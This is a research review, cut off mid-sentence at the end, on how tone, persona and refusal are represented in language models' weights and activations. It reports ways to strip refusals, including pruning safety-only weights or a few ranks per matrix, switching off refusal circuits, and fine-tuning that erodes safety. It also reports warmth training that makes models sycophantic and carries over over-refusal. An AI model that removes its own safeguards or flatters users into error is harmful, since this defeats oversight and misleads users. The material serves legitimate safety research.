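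The trait vectors follow a method from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi et al., 2025) that automatically produces a direction from a plain-language description of a trait such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, describes how developers can use these vectors to monitor a model's character or suppress traits that fine-tuning has introduced by accident. It also cites later work that built two vectors for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions and found that they could be combined algebraically. If that holds widely, a model can produce many tones from a few directions, without a separate one for each.

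Tone features also contribute to refusal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied how Qwen3 1.7B declines factual questions, usually about events after its training data ends. These are not safety refusals, which may have a different direction. Using a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents, Kazei found that the refusal direction consists largely of features for a style of speech, including hedging, official-sounding language, polite phrasing, the first person, apology, and the opening words "As of my knowledge cutoff".

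The apology latent was active on 97 percent of refusals, although the replies didn't contain the words associated with it, and strengthening it didn't make the model apologize. Strengthening the latent for the opening words changed the most likely first word to a refusal opener on all 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, but only about a third of the full replies were refusals. The evidence that the other features contribute to refusal is correlational, and the autoencoder reconstructs only about half of the variance in these activations.

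The autoencoder in this experiment comes from the base version of the model, so the base model probably already has features for these styles, and refusal draws on them. When Kazei pushed the model away from refusing, it invented answers to most of the questions it had refused, so the refusals weren't hiding much knowledge. Of the answers that had been correct, 93 percent stayed correct under the same push, so the direction seems to control how a reply starts and to have little effect on what the model knows.

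### What a warmer tone cost

The clearest evidence that tone can lower measured performance comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five chat models on the rewritten replies: Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o.

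The researchers tested the models before and after this training on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 percent, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, they estimate an average rise of 7.4 points. The size of the rise also depended on what else the user wrote:

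| Added to the question | Extra errors after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

This is an alignment tax in the broad sense, but most of it doesn't seem to come from lost capacity. The model's weights are the same whether or not the user is sad, so a missing fact can't explain why sadness increases the number of extra errors. The model may still have the fact but fail to recall it because emotional messages activate warmth features that interfere, or it may recall the fact and give an agreeable reply instead.

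The control experiments also suggest that tone does not displace knowledge. On MMLU and GSM8K, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, with one exception. When Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. If training any tone displaced knowledge, the cold models should have lost accuracy too. Instructing the original models to be warm, without changing their weights, also caused errors, although less consistently. When users stated a wrong belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama 70B.

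The researchers suggest that the models learned the trade-off from people, who often soften the truth to be kind. If so, examples of warm but honest disagreement might reduce the loss without a larger model.

The exception is Llama 8B, the smallest of the five models, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. If the trained tone takes up capacity, small models should be affected most. But fine-tuning can damage a small model in other ways, and the cold-style experiment didn't include Llama 8B, so we don't know whether training it to use a cold tone would have lowered its score just as much.

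### The argument from activity

Persona and tone could still take up more capacity than the few dimensions they use would suggest. Rarely active features take up little capacity because they are seldom active at the same time as others, but this doesn't apply to features of the Assistant's manner if they are active on nearly every reply. In Gemma 3 4B, Danilov and colleagues found that latents for the Assistant's characteristic traits, such as offering help, were active in about 82 percent of Assistant replies on average. A latent that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5 percent of replies, even when the model played a janitor or a dog.

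In the toy networks that Scherlis and colleagues analyzed, features active more than about 60 percent of the time got either a whole dimension or none. At layer 17 of Gemma, Danilov and colleagues counted 48 latents for tone and five that bring out the Assistant persona. If each had a whole dimension, these 53 latents would take up about 2 percent of the residual stream's 2,560 dimensions. If all of the dictionary's roughly 65,000 latents shared the space equally, these 53 would take up only about two dimensions.

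Even the higher figure may be too low, because the researchers discarded latents that were about equally active in Assistant replies, role-play and stories. This would remove any tone feature that is always active. On the other hand, their prompts were very emotional, which probably made a feature for validating feelings more active than usual.

Counting the replies in which a feature is active can also overstate how much capacity it takes up, because features interfere with one another at individual tokens. One latent that helps the model get into character was active in at least 90 percent of role-play replies but on only 1 to 3 percent of tokens, so it would still count as rare in the theory. Another was active on 21 to 43 percent of tokens.

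Some genuine features are active on a large share of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens. When they removed the subspace these latents span and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, almost no such latents appeared. The frequent features therefore seem to occupy a subspace that other features largely don't use, as expected if they would interfere too much with many others in shared dimensions. Many of these latents form pairs that point in opposite directions along the same line, so counting latents would overstate the number of dimensions by up to a factor of two.

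The frequent latents that Sun and colleagues identified include ones that track position in a sentence, the current topic, parts of speech and the first letter of the next word. None of their categories is a persona or a tone. This is only weak evidence that persona features are less frequent, because the study looked at general text, which has no single speaker throughout. A similar study of a chat model's replies would be more informative.

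The persona could also reduce the capacity available to other features without adding new directions, if its existing features become active more often. In pretraining text, a helpful consultant is one speaker among many, but post-training makes the features for that manner active in nearly every reply. Like other repurposed features, they would then interfere more often with any features that overlap with them. Only the part of the signal that varies from token to token would matter. The components in Gemma's base and chat versions match closely, which suggests that post-training doesn't rearrange the persona directions much to avoid this interference.

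### Evidence that would confirm or refute a cost

A simple test would be to measure the persona components' share of activation variance in a base model and its chat version on the same conversations. Equal shares would mean that post-training had not made these components more prominent. A larger share in the chat model would mean that it had, but would not by itself show that the model had less capacity for anything else.

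To test whether tone takes up capacity, researchers would need to train models and count the facts they learn. They could teach the same new facts to two groups of copies of a small base model, with the facts written in one fixed tone for the first group and in many tones, which the model must reproduce on request, for the second. If handling many tones takes up capacity, the second group should remember fewer facts once the models are nearly full, and the gap should shrink in larger models. If both groups remembered the same amount at every size, any effect of tone on capacity would be too small to matter. The facts would have to be tested in a neutral format, so that a difference in style didn't count as a difference in memory.

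For a model that has already lost accuracy, such as the warm Llama 8B, the quickest check would be to subtract the warmth direction while the model answers. If its MMLU score recovered, the knowledge would still be there. If the score didn't recover, testing the same model fine-tuned to sound cold could show whether warmth caused the loss or whether any similar fine-tuning would have.

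## How many weights refusal depends on

Directions, latents and variance all describe a model's activations, so they can miss changes that training makes to the weights. This probably happened with the medical training of Gemma 2 2B. Several groups have therefore studied the weights directly, by removing some of them, isolating them, or copying them from one model to another.

These studies generally find that a small fraction of a model's weights, often under 3 percent, determines whether it refuses or complies. Refusal may therefore take up little capacity, but the number of weights is an imperfect measure of this, because one weight can contribute to several abilities and a model may have weights to spare.

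### Scoring each weight twice

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early count of the weights refusal depends on in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, which are now several generations old.

The researchers collected two sets of text: harmful requests that the model refused, and ordinary instructions with helpful answers. For each weight, they estimated how much worse the model would predict the answers in each set if that weight were zero. Every weight therefore had one score for safety and another for general ability. They counted a weight as safety-only if it ranked near the top for safety but not for general ability. (The paper calls these individual weights "neurons", which usually means something larger.)

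They also ran a version of the analysis on ranks. A weight matrix is a sum of simple components, called ranks, each with output along a single direction. Each matrix in the 7-billion-parameter model has 4,096 ranks. In this version, "safety-only" means the part of the top safety ranks that is at right angles to the top ranks for general ability.

Wei and colleagues then measured the model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of reading, common sense and school science. Three of the tests offer two answers per question and three offer four, so guessing would average about 0.375. The last column of the table shows how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained.

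| Removed from Llama 2 7B | Amount | Average accuracy | Advantage over guessing that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.58 | All |
| Safety-only weights, smaller set | 0.86% of weights | 0.58 | All |
| Safety-only weights, larger set | 2.41% of weights | 0.51 | About two thirds |
| Safety-only ranks | 6 of 4,096 per matrix | 0.58 | All |
| Top safety weights, including shared ones | Under 3% of weights | About 0.35 | None |
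| Top safety rank, including any shared part | 1 of 4,096 per matrix | 0.38 | Almost none |

Without the larger set of safety-only weights, the model failed to refuse 92 percent of plainly worded harmful requests, though it had refused all of them before. Without the smaller set, it failed to refuse only 6 percent, but it became much easier to trick. The paper's summary figure of about 3 percent of weights refers to sets like the larger one. The loss of general ability, about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, is not trivial, though the paper describes it as mild.

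Removing ranks separated safety from general ability better. After the researchers removed six safety-only ranks from each matrix, the model failed to refuse 71 percent of plain requests, and its accuracy didn't change. The paper's summary figure is about 2.5 percent of ranks, because the researchers considered removing up to about 100. But removing 96 ranks affected refusals no more than removing six, which is 0.15 percent of the total.

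These refusal figures probably overstate the loss of safety somewhat. Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, so nonsense from a damaged model would also count.

### What the 3 percent leaves out

The last two rows of the table show that many of the weights most important for refusal are also important for other abilities. When the researchers removed the top safety weights without excluding the shared ones, the model did no better than guessing. Removing only the top safety rank from each matrix had nearly the same effect.

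Refusing a request also takes ordinary language abilities. To refuse a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognize fraud and produce a grammatical reply. Weights used for any of this will have high safety scores even if safety training never changed them.

The sizes of the safety-only sets imply that the top weights for safety and for general ability overlap much more than they would by chance. In one comparison, Wei and colleagues took the top 5 percent of weights for safety and excluded those in the top 5 percent for general ability. This left 2.41 percent of all weights, so about 52 percent of the top safety weights were also top weights for general ability, compared with 5 percent by chance. With the top 1 percent of each, the overlap was 37 percent, compared with 1 percent by chance. The researchers found less overlap in the MLP layers than in the attention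 layers.

The 3 percent figure therefore counts only the weights that researchers can separate from general ability, not all the weights that refusal uses. It also depends on the cutoffs they chose. A weight that just misses the top 5 percent for general ability still counts as safety-only if its safety score is high enough, which may explain why removing the larger set lowered accuracy. The researchers also looked only for sets smaller than 3 percent, so the figure partly reflects that limit.

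Neither counting the shared weights nor leaving them out measures capacity correctly. Counting them toward safety would overstate how much capacity safety takes up, because the model would need those weights anyway. Leaving them out could hide interference if safety training moved them away from their best values for other tasks.

### Base models already refuse

Weight counts from a finished chat model also don't show how much safety training added. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane et al., 2024) compares three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) with their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the requests and the chat models 90 percent. Both groups refused only 3 percent of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

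In Qwen and Gemma, the refusal direction from the chat model also controlled refusals in the base model. The researchers conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism these models already had. The results for LLaMA 1 were less clear. Its base version often responded that it didn't understand a request or couldn't help, and ablating the refusal direction did not stop it from refusing. Chat training may have changed the mechanism more in that model.

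A base model might refuse because its pretraining text included replies from earlier chat models. LLaMA 1's pretraining text predates ChatGPT's release, but developers trained the other two models after that release. Commenters on the post noted that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that Qwen2's data included instructions and text from earlier Qwen models. One commenter tested Pythia 12B, a base model trained on an older public dataset, and found that it refused 13 percent of harmful requests.

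If pretraining data now teach some refusal, comparing a base model with its chat version will miss part of the capacity that refusal uses. The comparison will still show what safety training added, which these results suggest was only part of a refusal mechanism.

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights responsible for these early refusals in Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They gave every row of every MLP weight matrix an on/off switch. They kept the weights fixed and trained the switches so that the rows left on would produce refusals and the other rows would produce compliant answers. A penalty kept the number of rows left on small.

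The resulting circuits contained 0.74 to 0.80 percent of the models' parameters. When the researchers ran each circuit with all other MLP rows off, it refused every harmful request in a test of 50 prompts. The intact models refused between 15 and 48 percent.

This doesn't mean that the ability to recognize harm fits into less than 1 percent of the parameters, because the researchers left all the attention layers on, and these could supply much of the information about the request. The paper reports no test of the isolated circuits on harmless requests, so they might have refused everything. That would be unsurprising, since the researchers chose the rows for their ability to produce refusals.

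Switching the circuits off gave stronger evidence. On 159 harmful requests, it nearly eliminated refusals in all three models. Switching off the same number of random rows had a smaller effect:

| Model | Refusals, intact | Without the circuit | Without random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61% | 1% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 1% | 42% |

The circuits clearly matter for refusal, but refusal in Qwen was so fragile that random damage removed more than half of it. The Mistral results also provide little evidence about base models, because the paper's appendix shows that the experiment used the instruction-tuned version.

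### Training only part of the model

Yu and colleagues next followed the circuit in Llama 3 8B during safety training. They searched for it at each of 20 checkpoints, starting from the previous circuit. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of rows in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap between successive circuits fell from 0.98 to 0.78. The later circuits had an overlap of about 0.60 with the circuit from before safety training, so they still shared about three quarters of their rows with it.

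However, separate searches at a single checkpoint found circuits with an overlap of only 0.26, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 41 percent of their rows. That is far more than the roughly 1 percent expected by chance, but the circuits still differ enough that there is no single set of refusal weights to count. Two such circuits in Llama would together cover about 1.2 percent of the parameters, and further searches would probably raise the total.

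Switching off one circuit almost eliminated refusals, which is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' interpretation of the low overlap as redundancy. If the circuits were true backups for one another, the others should still have produced refusals. The circuits may all depend on the rows they share, or some may be combinations that can produce refusals in isolation but not in the intact model.

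The researchers suspected that ordinary safety training lowers other abilities because it changes weights outside the refusal circuit. To test this, they trained models to refuse while restricting which weights could change. The results for Llama 3 8B, in percent, were:

| Weights that training could change | Harmful answers on HarmBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
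| None (original model) | 50.3 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 0.8 |
| All layers, with low-rank updates | 17.0 | 45.8 | 63.8 | 18.8 |
| The refusal circuit only | 5.7 | 48.9 | 64.9 | 1.6 |
| The same number of random MLP rows | 18.9 | 49.1 | 64.5 | 2.8 |

Training only the circuit produced the fewest harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It lowered the GSM8K score by 1.4 points, compared with 4.6 points for training all layers.

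The random rows are more informative about capacity. Training them preserved GSM8K and MMLU scores about as well as training the circuit did, so the smaller loss in these scores seems to come from changing fewer weights rather than the right ones. The choice of rows mattered more for safety. Across four repetitions, Llama gave harmful answers to an average of 5.5 percent of requests after circuit training and 20.3 percent after training random rows.

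If a model can learn to refuse by changing under 1 percent of its parameters, the larger loss from training all layers is unlikely to come from a shortage of capacity and looks more like interference from unnecessary changes. The comparison is imperfect because the circuit-trained model learned less about subtle cases. On 200 harmful XSTest requests that resemble harmless ones, its rate of harmful answers fell only from 64.5 to 62.0 percent, while training all layers reduced the rate to 50.5 percent. Learning those distinctions might require changing more weights.

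### Copying weights from an aligned model

Removing a weight can stop refusals just by damaging the model. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) avoided this problem by copying weights from a safety-trained model into an otherwise identical model without that training. They paired RealSafe-R1-7B with the DeepSeek reasoning model it comes from, and a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B with the original.

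For their largest test, the researchers chose 100 harmful requests that RealSafe refused and the DeepSeek model answered. Copying all of RealSafe's MLP weights into the DeepSeek model made it refuse 61 of them, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse only 8. In smaller tests with both pairs of models, copying the MLP weights always produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights.

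This difference partly reflects the number of weights involved. In the DeepSeek model, the MLP layers have about seven times as many weights as the attention layers, so if each weight mattered equally, we would expect roughly the observed 61 refusals against 8. In two of the three smaller tests with this pair, the attention weights produced more refusals per weight. The evidence that refusal depends especially on MLP weights is stronger for Llama, where MLP weights outnumber attention weights by about four to one. On one benchmark of 30 requests, copying the MLP weights produced 17 refusals, while copying the attention weights produced none.

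The same experiment shows that MLP and attention weights depend on each other. RealSafe had refused all 100 requests in the large test when the researchers selected them. Between them, the two partial copies refused at most 69, so at least 31 refusals seem to need more than either set of weights alone.

Zong and colleagues also divided the MLP layers into blocks of four and added them one at a time, each time choosing the block that produced the most refusals. In all six searches, covering two pairs of models and three benchmarks, the first choice was the block at layers 8 to 11, somewhat before the middle of the network. But the margins were small. On one benchmark, this block tied with others in both pairs, and the researchers chose it because it produced more answers that were safe without being refusals. In the large test, it produced 13 refusals by itself, while the next best block produced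 11.

The effects of the blocks are not additive. In Llama, no single block produced more than 2 refusals on any benchmark of 30 requests. On one of these benchmarks, the eight blocks produced 3 refusals in total when copied separately but 21 when copied together. Perhaps an early block strengthens a signal that only a later block with the same training can turn into a refusal. If so, adding up the effects of single blocks would greatly understate how many weights contribute to refusal.

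Adding another block sometimes reduced the number of refusals. In the large test, six blocks produced 64 refusals out of 100 and all seven produced 61. The researchers take this as evidence that blocks can work against one another, but the difference is well within chance. The comparison is also biased toward the six-block version, which was selected as the best of several candidates. A fall from 24 to 19 out of 30 in a smaller test is more suggestive but has the same bias.

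Copying the MLP weights also transferred over-refusal. The DeepSeek model with all of RealSafe's MLP weights refused 33 of 100 harmless requests that RealSafe had refused and the original model had answered. With only RealSafe's attention weights, it refused 2. If the same weights produce both correct and mistaken refusals, removing the mistaken ones may depend more on better training examples than on additional weights.

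### How the parts produce a refusal

Attention and MLP layers probably depend on each other because they do different things. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that an MLP neuron, which works on only one token, cannot by itself find the harmful part of a request. It can only transform and stabilize information about harm that is already in the residual stream, and attention brings much of that information there.

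In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, refusal seems to involve several stages of features. When a user asks how to make a bomb, features for bombs combine with features for making things and activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. These activate more general features for harmful requests, which lead to a refusal. The features for particular dangers activate mostly on text like the pretraining data, while the general ones activate mostly in conversations with a user. This suggests that the model learned about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connected them to a new, more general feature.

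An estimate of how many weights refusal depends on would include both the new connections and the older features for particular harms. There may be many new connections, since several dozen features regularly influence Haiku's refusals.

Haiku also has features that represent being unable to answer, which are active by default when a user asks a question. If the model recognizes the subject, other features suppress them. They are active when a user asks which sport an unknown person plays, but mostly inactive when the question is about Michael Jordan. A behavior like this needs some weights to trigger it and others to switch it off, and a count of the weights that cause refusals could miss the weights that switch them off.

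The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly concludes that finding refusal in particular components supports the idea that some refusal is modular, but doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added to an otherwise unchanged model.

### Shared, redundant or spare weights

The small number of weights that refusal depends on doesn't necessarily mean that refusal takes up little capacity. The evidence suggests that some weights have more than one use, that the model has backups for refusal, and that some weights store nothing.

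Refusal shares weights with other abilities, as the overlap in Llama 2 shows, so it uses more weights than the safety-only ones. But it doesn't take up proportionally more capacity, because a model can add a behavior by sharing weights without giving up much room.

Second, a model may be able to refuse in more than one way. If refusals stop only when several mechanisms fail, the smallest set of weights whose removal stops them will include only part of each mechanism. Wei and colleagues found signs that a model can at least learn to bypass a mechanism. They kept up to two thirds of Llama 2's weights fixed, starting with those most important for safety, and trained the rest on ordinary instructions. Refusals still largely disappeared after 100 examples, so changes to the other weights apparently bypassed the fixed ones. In other experiments, fixing selected components did preserve refusals,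 so the result may depend on which components researchers choose.

Information about harm is also more widespread than the smallest refusal circuits suggest. In Llama 2 7B, simple classifiers could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95 percent accuracy from the output of about half of the 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up the attention layers. Not all of these heads necessarily contribute to refusal, because harmful and harmless instructions also differ in topic and wording, and a model has to represent those differences to answer.

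Third, some weights may be spare. Wei and colleagues removed about 45 percent of the weights in Llama 2 13B, choosing those with the lowest safety scores, and average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests stayed above 0.5. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing 10 percent at random lowered accuracy below 0.5. Many weights therefore contribute little to these tests, and safety training could presumably use some of them without a noticeable loss. But the tests cover only a small part of what a model knows, and newer models, which usually train on much more text for their size, may have fewer weights to spare.

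Some researchers propose finding the units that a pretrained model hardly needs and restricting safety training to them. Early experiments suggest that this can considerably reduce the alignment tax. The result for the random rows in Llama 3 8B is consistent with this, since training them reduced performance only slightly, although nobody had checked whether they were redundant.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) finds that current models rely on a small group of attention heads for safety, which makes them easier to attack. Its training method switches off heads at random, so that the model has to spread the safety behavior across more of them. The resulting models resisted attacks better and their general performance did not get worse, which suggests that the additional heads had spare capacity.

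The main risk of using units that seem redundant is that they may not be. Researchers judge a unit by its effect on a limited sample of text, and a unit that stores rare facts could have almost no effect on that sample. Superposition theory predicts that a model short of capacity first loses rare knowledge of little general use. A developer could check for this by testing the model on many obscure facts before and after safety training, then comparing the number forgotten with the number forgotten when the same units are trained for equally long on harmless text.

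## The search for a separate safety subspace

If refusal had its own set of directions in the weights, a developer could protect them during later training and count them to measure how much room refusal takes up. Several methods for keeping models safe during fine-tuning assume that such a safety subspace exists. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of five open Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, that found no such subspace. This is the strongest evidence so far that safety has no subspace of its own, although it doesn't rule out a small one.

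### Building a candidate subspace

Post-training changes each weight matrix from W₀ in the base model to W_A in the chat model. Ponkshe and colleagues decompose the difference, Δ_A = W_A − W₀, into simple components ordered by size. The directions of the k largest components, written as the columns of a matrix U_k, span the candidate subspace. The matrix P_k = U_k U_kᵀ projects any later update onto it.

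Post-training teaches a model much more than safety. The researchers therefore built a second candidate by fine-tuning base models only on safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions with safe and unsafe answers.

They used two measures of overlap. The energy-kept ratio is the share of a later update Δ_T that lies inside the candidate subspace:

E_k = ‖P_k Δ_T‖² / ‖Δ_T‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The other measure, mode subspace overlap (MSO), compares two updates or two sets of activations directly. For each one, the researchers take the fewest leading directions that hold a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are these k₁ and k₂ directions, then

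MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

MSO is 0 when the subspaces are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. Two random subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions in a d-dimensional space have an average MSO of max(k₁, k₂)/d, or about 0.1 for 100 and 200 directions in 2,048 dimensions. If one subspace is a single direction, MSO equals Young's tax rate. Both measures ignore sign, so an update and its exact opposite count as identical.

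### Keeping or removing the leading directions

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned copies of each chat model on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 unsafe answers. They kept only the part of each update inside the candidate subspace and added it back to the chat model. As controls, they used the same number of directions, either chosen at random from Δ_A or taken from a random matrix. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5.

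The leading directions contained no more of either update's energy than random directions did, but they usually had a larger effect. In Llama 3.2 1B, the full math update raised accuracy from 13 to 36 percent. The part in the leading quarter of directions raised it to 21 percent, and the part in a random quarter of Δ_A's directions raised it to 16 percent. The full harmful update raised harmfulness from 2.80 to 4.07. Its part in the leading quarter raised it to 3.29, and its part in the random quarter raised it to 3.11.

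The table expresses the results for all five models as a share of the full update's effect, calculated from the paper's rounded scores.

| Model | Math gain, leading quarter | Math gain, random quarter | Added harm, leading quarter | Added harm, random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
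| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions reflect general learning, not safety, because they amplify useful and harmful training alike. Results from the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the other three, the leading directions had a clear advantage over random ones for harmful training but little or none for math. Keeping half of the directions gives a similar pattern. The math differences in these three models are only about one percentage point of accuracy and could be chance, but they leave open whether the leading directions are more closely connected to safety than the researchers conclude.

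Both candidates also have weaknesses. Δ_A contains everything the developer taught the model after pretraining, including math. That training raised Qwen 1.5B's math accuracy from 21 to 47 percent, so Δ_A's leading directions would probably help with math. The safety-only candidate avoids this problem, but its training made the models only a little safer. It lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's chat version scored 1.74. Its leading directions may therefore contain little of what makes a finished chat model refuse.

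In the second experiment, the researchers mixed harmful answers into the math data, fine-tuned on the mixture, and removed the part of the update in the leading directions. If these directions had carried mainly the harmful part, harmfulness should have fallen faster than math accuracy, but both fell. Compared with removing random directions, removing the leading ones reduced math accuracy more sharply and harmfulness at a similar rate. The exact size of the effect is unclear because the captions on the paper's tables for this experiment describe keeping the directions rather than removing them.

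These edits did not cause general damage to the models. In the two Qwen models that the researchers checked, MMLU scores stayed within about a point, and the models still refused few harmless requests. The models therefore lost recent progress in math but kept their older knowledge. The experiment shows that useful and harmful lessons share directions during training, but not that safety had displaced anything.

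### Comparing updates and activations directly

A safety subspace might still exist outside the leading directions of Δ_A, so in their third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with one another. Alignment training and harmful training change safety in opposite directions, so if safety had its own subspace, their updates should overlap the most.

All pairs of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would. But the alignment and harmful updates were not the most similar pair in any layer of the five models. The math and harmful updates generally overlapped more. When the researchers replaced the alignment update with the safety-only update, it overlapped most with the math update.

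The math and harmful updates may be similar simply because both start from the same chat model and use the same training settings, whereas the alignment update starts from the base model and results from the developer's much longer training. This can't explain the result for the safety-only update, because the math and harmful updates in that comparison also share a starting point, yet the math update was closer to the safety-only update than the harmful update was.

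*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that the weight changes from different kinds of narrow harmful training point in similar directions and share low-dimensional subspaces. This would contradict Ponkshe and colleagues only if useful training did not change the weights in those subspaces.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave the models 5,000 math prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, then compared the activations at the last generated token. The math and harmful activations overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some models they overlapped more than the two harmful sets did with each other. In Qwen 1.5B, the result was similar when the researchers replaced the math prompts with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusal.

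### Three meanings of "separate"

The overlap in activations is compatible with the finding that a single direction controls refusal. Suppose harmful prompts produce an activation of +5 along some direction, harmless prompts produce −5, and the two sets are otherwise alike. They span the same subspace, so their MSO is 1, yet a threshold at zero separates them perfectly. Or suppose each set uses 100 directions and they share 99. The MSO is then at least 0.99, and a direction they don't share could still control refusal.

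*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) builds its safety subspace mainly from the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless inputs, which is closer to how the refusal direction is defined. It studies guard models, which screen the inputs and outputs of other models. These models start with a structured boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, but fine-tuning on harmless data can destroy it. The paper reports that after such fine-tuning, the refusal rate of one guard model, Granite Guardian, fell from 85 percent to zero.

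This fits how Ponkshe and colleagues reconcile their results with steering. They accept that researchers can find directions that control refusal in a fixed model, but dispute that these directions form a subspace that is specific to safety and remains so when training continues. An earlier version of their paper had the broader title *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, without the word "linearly".

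*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "safety subspace" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean the directions in which weights can change without altering the model's outputs on harmful prompts. Counting these directions would measure how much room safety leaves for other things.

The safety-only weights that Wei and colleagues found are also mostly compatible with these results, since a model could have many shared directions and a few separable ones.

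Ponkshe and colleagues' broadest claim, that no linear subspace of the weights captures safety in isolation, conflicts with a result from Wei and colleagues, who stopped most refusals in Llama 2 7B by removing six ranks per matrix, without lowering general accuracy. Ponkshe and colleagues did not test directions like these, because they ranked directions by how much training had changed the weights along them, not by their effect on refusal. Their smallest subspace contained 1 percent of the directions and had almost no effect, raising harmfulness in Llama 2 7B from 1.74 to only 1.81. Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments give good reason to doubt that the largest changes from post-training can serve as a safety filter, but they are a weak test for a subspace of a few dimensions.

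### Why right angles may not last

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive a model's answers are to changes in its weights. For each answer, they computed the gradient g, which gives the effect of every weight on the answer's log-probability. They then averaged ggᵀ over many answers to estimate the Fisher information matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues are the most sensitive directions.

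In the model before safety training, the most sensitive direction in each block of weights accounted for 49 percent of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27 percent for answers to science questions. By another measure, refusals depended on about 8 directions and science answers on about 11. But refusals tend to be worded alike, which would make their gradients similar anyway. The figures also don't show whether refusals and science answers depend on the same directions.

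A random update would barely affect such a small set, but training updates are not random. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) shows mathematically that an update can start at right angles to the safety directions and still turn toward them.

An example with two directions shows how. Suppose that moving along x improves a new task, that refusal depends on y, and that the task's loss is

L = −x + cxy

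At the start, x and y are both zero and the gradient has no component along y, so training appears not to affect refusal. As x grows, the gradient gains a component along y. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about −ct²/2. If the damage to refusal is proportional to y², it grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

The paper proves a general version of this, with a minimum rate of damage early in training, under three conditions: safety depends sharply on a few directions, the first step of training is nearly at right angles to them, and the task's loss curves toward them (in the example, c is not zero). The researchers found evidence for the first condition. They did not measure the third, because that would take too much computing, and they did not check the fourth-power law over the course of training. The theory therefore shows that training can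 damage safety even when it starts nearly at right angles to these directions, but not how often this happens. If it happens often, methods that confine training to directions at right angles to safety would have to keep updating those directions.

The paper's experiments used Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights in the ordinary way, then measured how much each update overlapped with the sensitive directions. The overlap was larger for harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice than for most harmless data. The researchers also tested a set of 100 instructions with no harmful content, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Training on this set raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale of 1 to 5, but the overlap was not clearly larger than for the harmless sets.

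The overlap did not predict harmfulness well for low-rank updates. Llama's harmfulness stayed at about 1.1 after low-rank training on math or conversation summaries, although the paper describes some loss of safety as unavoidable.

Two other results support the idea that the initial angle is a poor guide:

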